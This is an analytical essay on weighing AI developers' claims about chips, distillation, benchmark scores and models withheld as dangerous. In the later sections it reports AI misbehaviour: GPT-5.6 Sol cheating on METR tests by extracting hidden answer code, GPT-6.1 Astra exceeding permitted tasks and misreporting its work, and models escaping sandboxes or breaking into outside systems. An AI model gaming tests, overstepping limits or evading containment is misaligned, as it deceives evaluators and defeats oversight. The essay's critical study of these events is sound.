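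V3 matters less for export controls than many people thought in early 2025. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American restrictions and could sell it to China until the rules tightened in October 2023. V3 is therefore evidence of how much a company can do with 2,048 fairly good American chips, but not of what it could do without them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has an interest in getting the bans lifted, but the remark still suggests that DeepSeek needed the chips.

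### Did Z.ai use only Huawei chips?

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the company said it had trained the GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips, with no Nvidia hardware at any stage. The article does not quote Z.ai saying this.

Z.ai's own announcement was narrower. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported it on 17 June in *智谱上线并开源GLM-5.2* (2026) ("Zhipu launches and open-sources GLM-5.2"; Zhipu is the company's Chinese name). The report lists eight Chinese chip platforms that can handle the model's *inference* (running the finished model for users). Neither the report nor Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, mentions the chips used in training. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an independent summary of the release, lists GLM-5.2's specific training data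 and methods as undisclosed.

Z.ai's technical report on the first model in the family, *GLM-5* (2026), has a section on running the model on Chinese chips. Engineers compressed the model to fit on a single Huawei machine and rewrote its most demanding operations. The sections on training do not name a chip maker, but one passage hints at Nvidia. During the stage of training in which the model learns by trial and error, the engineers tried a sorting operation written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and rejected it because it made training unstable. This doesn't prove that Z.ai trained the model on Nvidia chips, because the engineers may have tested the operation on a small separate system, and some Chinese chips can run translated CUDA code.

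The claim seems to have become stronger as people repeated it. A post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, is also titled *GLM-5* and credits Reuters with reporting that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, though it notes that the company had not confirmed this. But according to Reuters, Z.ai said the domestic chips were "for inference". In January 2026, Z.ai did announce that it had trained another model, a much smaller image generator called GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. If the same were true of GLM-5, its flagship, the company would have had good reason to say so.

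Z.ai also had reasons not to correct others who made the boast for it. The Indian Express' *What is GLM-5.2, China’s latest open-weight AI model* reports that Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and has strong backing from the Chinese government. Its shares rose by as much as 42 percent on 22 June, and some early investors could start selling theirs on 8 July. Z.ai has also been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025, so admitting to newly acquired Nvidia chips might expose whoever supplied them.

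The supply of chips offers an independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. A cluster of 100,000 910Bs would have taken half of Huawei's output that year, which is possible for a favoured company but a lot for one start-up. Epoch also found that over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. That share has probably fallen since, but it is still a reason to want good evidence for any claim that a model was trained on Chinese chips.

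The claim that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips is more likely wrong than right. The claim that the model can run on Huawei chips is much easier to believe, because anyone with the right Huawei machine can download the weights and test this. In August Z.ai said that more than 100,000 Chinese chips were serving all the users of a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at a cost similar to Nvidia's. Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips* reports that the company would not confirm who had supplied them. Customers can measure the service's speed and price, but they cannot see which chips it uses.

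### The distillation allegations

A developer's training cost may also be low because the developer distilled a stronger model, in which case somebody else did part of the work. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

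The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It says they hid the traffic behind resellers called "transfer stations" and spread it over pools of shared accounts. It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

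Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8, so ten billion tokens would cost about $250,000 at the list price, a small addition to DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. The larger omission is the money that American companies spent building the models that produced the answers. A developer that copies those models avoids that expense, but only if someone else has already built a better model.

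The advisory's passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot name the models and skills that each company supposedly copied, but include no account records or sample exchanges that outsiders could examine. The DeepSeek passage also contains a mistake, or at least a confusion. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek had released both models. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025, which is also after the period the agencies give. They may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but in that case most of the list is irrelevant to the $5.6 million training run.

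American companies have given somewhat more detail. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports tighter export controls. Only Anthropic can see the full logs.

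According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory accuses Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to teach its models to reason. Some of the best evidence comes from Z.ai's own report on GLM-5, which states that its engineers chose mathematics and science problems that their previous model usually failed but that "stronger teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. Z.ai therefore used American models to help train its own, but by its account they helped select the problems, which is much less than the agencies allege.

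Chinese replies have mostly been general. In July, after the US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions over distillation, Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) cited Chinese experts who dismissed "groundless claims" and credited China's progress to its talent, infrastructure and large market. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and the article offers no technical evidence. DeepSeek had been more specific in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. It said the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not collected them on purpose.

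It seems very likely that some distillation took place, but how much it contributed to the Chinese models is much less certain. If distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy, as the agencies claim, their progress should slow when American developers block their accounts or withhold their best models. If it mainly saves time, they should keep improving. Distillation from Claude doesn't make a model less useful to the people who download it.

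### Power, buildings and chips

Some evidence about computing does not depend on anyone's account of a training run. Commercial satellites can photograph a large data centre's land, substations and rows of cooling equipment, even during construction. The coolers have to be outdoors because they remove the heat that almost all of the electricity becomes. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, had a capacity of 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. That made it the largest AI data centre in operation, according to the estimate.

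Such traces come close to what Jervis called an index, because hiding them would be very expensive and faking them would cost nearly as much as building the real thing. Claims can also be checked against company accounts. If a listed company claims to have bought $50 billion of chips, its audited accounts should show the spending, and its suppliers' accounts should show the sales.

If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, Colossus 2 could run between 470,000 and 630,000 chips. With 500,000 chips, it would take under six hours to use as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek reported for V3, although nobody could divide the work that neatly. An observer can conclude that xAI can attempt far larger training runs than V3, or serve an enormous number of users, but not that it has trained a good model.

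By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed only about 3 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building can draw. A satellite search for giant data centres would have missed the cluster that trained V3. Companies can also rent chips abroad, and a photograph of a data centre in Malaysia does not show whose model is running inside.

Even an exact count of chips would leave capability very uncertain, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Estimates of this gain range from about 3 to about 60 times a year. After two years, the same chips could therefore match the earlier performance of 9 times as many chips or 3,600 times as many, depending on which estimate is right. The gains also differ between companies, and the best methods are often secret.

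Physical evidence is more useful for judging how widely a developer can use a model it already has. Global Times reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it was running short of computing capacity. A company with spare chips would lose revenue by turning away paying customers, so this is better evidence of a shortage than a slow website would be. A government that wanted to run a million copies of such a model would need many more chips and the electricity to power them, and would have trouble hiding either.

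## How much is a benchmark score worth?

Most observers rely on benchmark scores to judge how good a developer's models are, since counting its chips does not reveal this. Developers publish scores with almost every new model. A score depends on many choices that the developer often makes and outsiders may not see, so it is not as simple a measurement as it looks.

For example, SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, tests models on 500 bugs that people reported and fixed in 12 public software projects. The model gets the original bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the bug. Tests that the model has not seen then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. A bug counts as fixed only if every test passes, and the model's score is the percentage of bugs it fixes.

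A language model relies on surrounding software, called a *harness*, to carry out its commands, such as opening a file or running a program, and return the results. The choice of harness, the time the model is allowed, and the definition of success can each raise the score without improving the model. A developer can also raise the score by training on the questions, testing many versions of the model, or publishing only the best results.

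### Seeing the answers beforehand

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If a model can really solve 60 percent of a test's problems and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the whole test, it will score 68 percent.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked three models for contamination by using GPT-5 to prompt each one repeatedly about the test's problems. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had all memorized details. Gemini produced a problem's description and the correct fix when given only the problem's ID number.

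In another case, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had information about the setting from a later version of the software. The problem was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

The models could have seen the answers without anyone cheating, because the problems come from public code that many developers use for training. OpenAI's examples prove that all three models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how many points this added to their scores.

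### Picking the best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, lets visitors ask two unnamed models whatever they like and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 50 points above another should win about 57 percent of the contests between them.

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in a ranking of AI models. Users were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that users could not get. Gülen (2025) notes in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that Meta later admitted to promoting scores from a different version than the one it gave developers.

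*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena contests and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Meta had also privately tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. The Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

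Picking the highest-scoring of several versions helps a developer even if all the versions are equally good, because ratings depend partly on luck. Researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. If luck typically moves a rating by about 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

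How much Meta gained is unclear. The researchers claim in their summary that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, but in the main text of the same section they give about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these numbers came from a simulation whose spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new visitors voted.

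The organisers also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, but a developer who publishes only the best of many scores benefits from this kind of error.

New votes remove the luck, but developers still gain an advantage by choosing the version that Arena visitors like best. LMArena considers this legitimate because it helps developers find their best models. That is a fair answer if the developer then releases the version it tested, but Meta did not release the version of Maverick it had tested. Willison complained that an early reply from the Arena ignored the unpublished scores of the rejected versions.

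LMArena has since promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. Singh and her colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a developer can test at once. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, so they have a stake in its rules. But LMArena does not deny that developers tested many versions privately, and says any developer may do so.

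### Why did o3's score fall from 25 percent to 10?

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that usually take specialists hours or days. It scored slightly over 25 percent, while earlier models had scored less than 2 percent (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released version and got about 10 percent (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

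ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December preview and could not use as much computation per question. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the December score was obtained with "aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, or an earlier set of 180 problems where Epoch used 290.

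The change of problems probably can't explain the gap by itself. Ten percent of 290 problems is 29. Even if all 29 came from the earlier set of 180, the released o3 would have scored only 16 percent on that set.

Computation and software seem to matter more. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, noted that OpenAI had announced two scores for o3 on the benchmark, at most 10 percent and at least 25 percent. He did not know how OpenAI had produced the higher score, but was "pretty sure" the public could not get that performance. Scores for a smaller model, o3-mini, also varied widely. It scored 11 percent in Epoch AI's own test, while *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* cites 20 percent when it had eight tries at each problem and 32 percent when it used a Python tool.

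The 25 percent score may therefore have been a genuine result for a system that customers couldn't buy. A rival government would still want to know about it, because a state can spend much more on computation per question than an ordinary customer can.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions, except those to 50 problems, which Epoch AI was withholding. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had to take the company's word that it hadn't.

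### What should a model be allowed to remember?

GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness alone can matter. The test is a collection of puzzle games with no instructions. The model has to work out the rules by playing, and scores higher if it needs fewer moves. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, tried Astra with two harnesses.

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that the public cannot see:

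| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better with reasoning off than it did without the adapter at maximum reasoning. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI had argued that testing a model without OpenAI's own features understates what it can do, because customers use those features. On the test's public games, the features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. ARC Prize, however, uses a common harness so that it can compare models from different companies on the same terms.

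Both figures are right. An analyst who wants to know what Astra can do in practice should use 99.9 percent, since a company or an army would use the features too. The 62.7 percent figure is better for comparing Astra with another company's model, unless that model was also tested with its own developer's features.

### Leaving out the bad results

OpenAI put Astra's 99.9 percent near the top of its launch announcement. The figure then spread alongside Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW had published the comparison itself. Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol on the standard harness, so an honest comparison would also have been impressive.

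Developers can also choose which benchmarks to mention. Suppose two models are equally good and each has an even chance of scoring higher on any of 20 tests. Either developer has a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least five tests on which its own model scores higher. It can publish a table of only those five, and every number in it will be accurate.

Leaving unanswered problems out of a score can also inflate it. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at its highest reasoning setting on an earlier benchmark, the model answered only 37 of 100 problems and got 82 percent of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30 percent. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the problems o3 finished seemed to be the easier ones.

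### When the model cheats

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a programming task can be before a model fails half the time. It measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and calls the estimate the model's 50 percent *time horizon*.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

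| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

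Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmarks and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

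These numbers differ by a factor of more than 20, which could happen without any dishonesty at OpenAI. A developer could have run the test itself, announced 270 hours, and described its method accurately.

### When the test is wrong

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that many tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never gave, so they rejected correct repairs that used a different one. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

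That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. If none of them could be solved honestly, even a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. CAISI used the same benchmark to compare DeepSeek V4 with American models, so the gaps of a few points in that row mean little. A much higher score might even be suspicious, since a model that has memorized the original repair can also reproduce the function names.

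OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken problems, while a separate team of engineers found 249. Some of these problems had tests that rejected good repairs, and others had tests that accepted incomplete ones.

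Leading models had improved from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on the coding benchmark in eight months. If 200 of the problems are broken, only 72.6 percent are sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. It may have guessed what the tests checked for, remembered the answer or submitted an incomplete repair that the tests didn't catch. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

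OpenAI competes on these tests and has an interest in which ones people use, but its audits also cast doubt on its own models' scores. Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems.

### What makes a score strong evidence?

A high benchmark score is strong evidence of capability only if a weak model would probably not have achieved it. Several precautions make it harder for a developer to get one with a weak model.

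A *held-out test* prevents memorisation by using questions the developer has not seen, such as CAISI's private questions. But testing a closed model through its developer's interface reveals the questions to the developer, so they may no longer be secret when the next model is tested. Open-weight models avoid this problem because they can be run on other companies' servers, as Epoch AI did with DeepSeek-V3.2 to protect its questions.

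An independent tester has less reason to favour the developer, although independence is a matter of degree. The right to publish a bad result seems more important than who paid for the test. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. Epoch AI accepted payment from xAI to test Grok 4, but signed no such agreement and kept full control of what it published.

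Testers also need to set the harness, the budget and the scoring rules before they see the results. METR's 11.3 hours is the best of its three figures for comparing Sol with earlier models, because METR had already been using the rule that produced it. But fixed rules can become outdated. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text models could use on FrontierMath tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching the old limit. It then retested several leading models under the new one.

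The tester should report every version, attempt and unfinished problem, for the same reason that a developer demonstrating a model should disclose the model's failures. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them.

These precautions don't settle what the test measures. Because o3 scored 25 percent on FrontierMath, Glazer had expected it to win a gold medal easily at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that this was a mistake, since o3-mini with a Python tool did about as well on FrontierMath but was nowhere near gold-medal standard.

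### When can outsiders trust a developer's own score?

A developer's own score can be good evidence before anyone has checked it, if outsiders will soon repeat the test. Suppose an inflated score gains the developer 10 units in publicity and getting caught loses it 20. The developer then loses 8 on average by exaggerating if the chance of getting caught is 90 percent, but gains 6 if the chance is 20 percent.

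Outsiders sometimes confirm the scores that developers report. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, describes reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. CAISI also reproduced some scores that DeepSeek and Z.ai had published.

Retesting by outsiders can discourage exaggeration only if the developer releases the model it tested and describes the harness and budget, and the outsiders have access to the same questions. Epoch AI had the questions used to test o3, but OpenAI had described its settings only loosely, and the model it released in April was different from the one it had tested in December. The lower score in April therefore could not prove that the December score was false, since even a developer that had exaggerated could have attributed the gap to the different model and settings.

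Repeating a test also doesn't fix its flaws. The Center for AI Safety confirmed that GPT-5.4 got the score OpenAI had reported, but on a benchmark that OpenAI now considers about 30 percent broken. If a developer doesn't give outsiders access to a model, they can't repeat the test, so an announced score is worth little more than the developer's word.

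## What does it mean when a developer withholds a model as too dangerous?

Sometimes a developer announces that it has built a very powerful model that is too dangerous to sell. Most outsiders can't test the model, so the claim looks like cheap talk. Those who believe it anyway usually reason that the developer is giving up revenue, which a company that only wanted to look impressive would not do.

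The trouble is that a good model would earn more than a bad one, so the developer of a bad model gives up less by withholding it. Spence's education signal worked because it cost the more productive applicants less, and here the cost runs the other way. What partly rescues the argument is that selling a truly dangerous model has a price too, in lawsuits, regulation and lost reputation. Suppose the announcement is worth 5 units of publicity to any developer:

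| Model | Profit given up | Damage avoided | Publicity gained | Net result of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful and dangerous | 10 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Powerful but safe to sell | 10 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Weak | 2 | 0 | 5 | +3 |

When a developer withholds a model, an observer can infer that the model is either dangerous or weak, but not which. An outside test that weak models fail would distinguish the two.

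We can rule out even the middle row, the powerful but safe model, only if withholding it really costs the developer that much. If the model would bring in 10 but cost 9 to run, the developer gives up only 1 by withholding it and gets 5 in publicity, for a net gain of 4. If the developer can still earn 6 by selling access to a few large customers, it gains 1. It also gains if publicity is worth 12 instead of 5, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares.

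The precedent is GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version, saying that people might misuse the full one. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models, so it gave up little or no revenue by waiting. Once the full model was out, anyone could confirm that it wrote about as well as OpenAI had said. The wave of misuse some people feared did not obviously follow, so the evidence supported the claim about capability better than the claim about danger.

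### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) in critical infrastructure. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it had not put on sale.

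It is hard to say how much money Anthropic gave up. It set a price of $125 per million output tokens, five times what it charges for Opus 4.8. The price could reflect a model that is expensive to run, or a product with no equal. Limited access may have brought in little at first because Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, though the credits cost it only the computing and the partners could become large customers. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model* reports that Anthropic also hoped to let people use models of this class at scale later. Under that plan, it was postponing much of the revenue.

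Some security professionals suspected hype. In *Mythos or mirage*, a post for the consultancy Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) urged them to "look past the marketing" to the burdens the model would place on their teams. The post criticizes the excitement around Mythos more than the decision to withhold it, and Airbus Protect itself sells security services. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that governments clearly wanted independent verification despite the disagreement over Mythos.

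The UK's AISI had early access and had been testing models' cyber skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These results bear on Anthropic's claims unevenly:

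| Anthropic's claim | What AISI's tests add |
|---|---|
| Mythos is much better at cyber tasks than earlier models | Supported. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025 |
| It can find and exploit flaws by itself | Supported in controlled tests, in which staff directed it to attack and gave it network access |
| It has found thousands of unknown flaws in critical infrastructure | Not tested |
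| It poses extraordinary risks to cybersecurity | Supported for small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. The tests did not reach well-defended ones |

The last row matters most for a rival government. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. Mythos also failed a second simulation, of an industrial system, although it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part.

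Software makers can check the claim about thousands of flaws one flaw at a time. The Tech Outlook mentions two that programmers have since patched, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. These are good evidence that the model can find flaws people have missed, but weak evidence that it has found thousands.

In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Two equally good models would differ by three or more successes in ten about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 on the company-network attack is weak evidence of improvement. The industrial result is more informative, because no model had finished that simulation before.

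OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the company-network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI had not withheld it. An analyst who ranked the two companies by what they refused to sell would therefore have ranked them incorrectly. A decision to withhold depends on a company's policy and safeguards as well as on its model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its "Critical" level for cyber capability, but to limit the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

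OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not reliable enough. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the original Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily when it meets an obstacle.

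Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time, and reliability is how consistently it does what its user asked and nothing else. Unreliability matters more to some users than to others. If Mythos has a 30 percent chance of finishing an attack on each independent attempt, an attacker who can try ten times has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once (though on a real network the first failure might alert the defenders). A bank has no use for a model that does its accounts correctly three times in ten, or for one that misreports its work.

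Shelving GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI little. It had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that same month and could keep selling them. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), two to seven weeks after an October release would have happened. OpenAI lost only the extra revenue that GPT-6.1 would have earned over GPT-6 during that delay.

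OpenAI's announcement said that GPT-6.1 was more capable but also less honest and less obedient. The admission that it was less honest and obedient is more believable, because few customers want to hear it. But regulators were watching OpenAI closely after its agents had broken into outside systems, and looking cautious may have been worth some embarrassment. Nobody outside the company could test the claim of greater capability, because OpenAI never released the model. A company with a disappointing new model could also have blamed safety. GPT-6.2 shows that OpenAI had a better model to sell by November, but not how good GPT-6.1 was in September.

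### Pausing training

OpenAI also paused training twice. On 18 August it announced that it was slowing work on its most advanced models and moving resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment it was running in. OpenAI said it restarted the largest paused run ten days later while still holding back some smaller experiments. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the pause might put OpenAI's releases behind Anthropic's while both companies were preparing to sell shares.

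The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, although the two stories broke within days of each other and are easy to confuse. OpenAI stopped training and some other uses of its most capable models, and resumed after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

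Pausing training for eleven days is expensive for a company with enormous data centres, but OpenAI could have used some of those chips for other work. The pause is evidence that OpenAI distrusted its own security. It is much weaker evidence of the model's capability, because even a less capable model could exploit an obvious security gap.

OpenAI's work during the pause produced better evidence of capability. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the Brotli project has since published a record of the flaw, so outsiders can confirm that it existed. The discovery is somewhat less impressive, though still useful, because Brotli's programmers had already fixed the root cause in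 their source code in February, without knowing that it was a security problem or releasing a new version.

### What a resignation proves

A person can make a sacrifice too. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

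This is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, because someone only promoting Anthropic would have waited two more months. It is also fairly good evidence about his colleagues' beliefs, which he was well placed to observe. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) publicly agreed that "we really do earnestly believe" it, and put the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade at more than 10 percent.

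Coxon's belief could be sincere and still be wrong. He had seen how companies train models, but that couldn't show him what AI will do by 2030. Suppose an honest researcher in his position would become this worried 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not. Even perfect proof of his sincerity would then give a likelihood ratio of only 2. The true ratio may be lower, because these companies employ thousands of people and a few would probably resign in alarm even if the alarm were mistaken. His colleague's agreement adds less than an independent opinion would, because the two men worked at the same company and probably formed their views from much the same evidence.

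### A Chinese plot or an American one?

Coxon's sacrifice did not even convince everyone that he was sincere. Elon Musk called his post a "psy-op" (psychological operation), a term people now use loosely for any statement they think is fake and serves someone's hidden interests. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) collects such charges from both countries. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that the campaign for a pause must be manufactured because China has no similar groups. President Trump claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

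Sacks's argument is weak. The Chinese government controls public debate much more tightly than the American government does, so China would probably have few protest groups whether or not the American ones were sincere.

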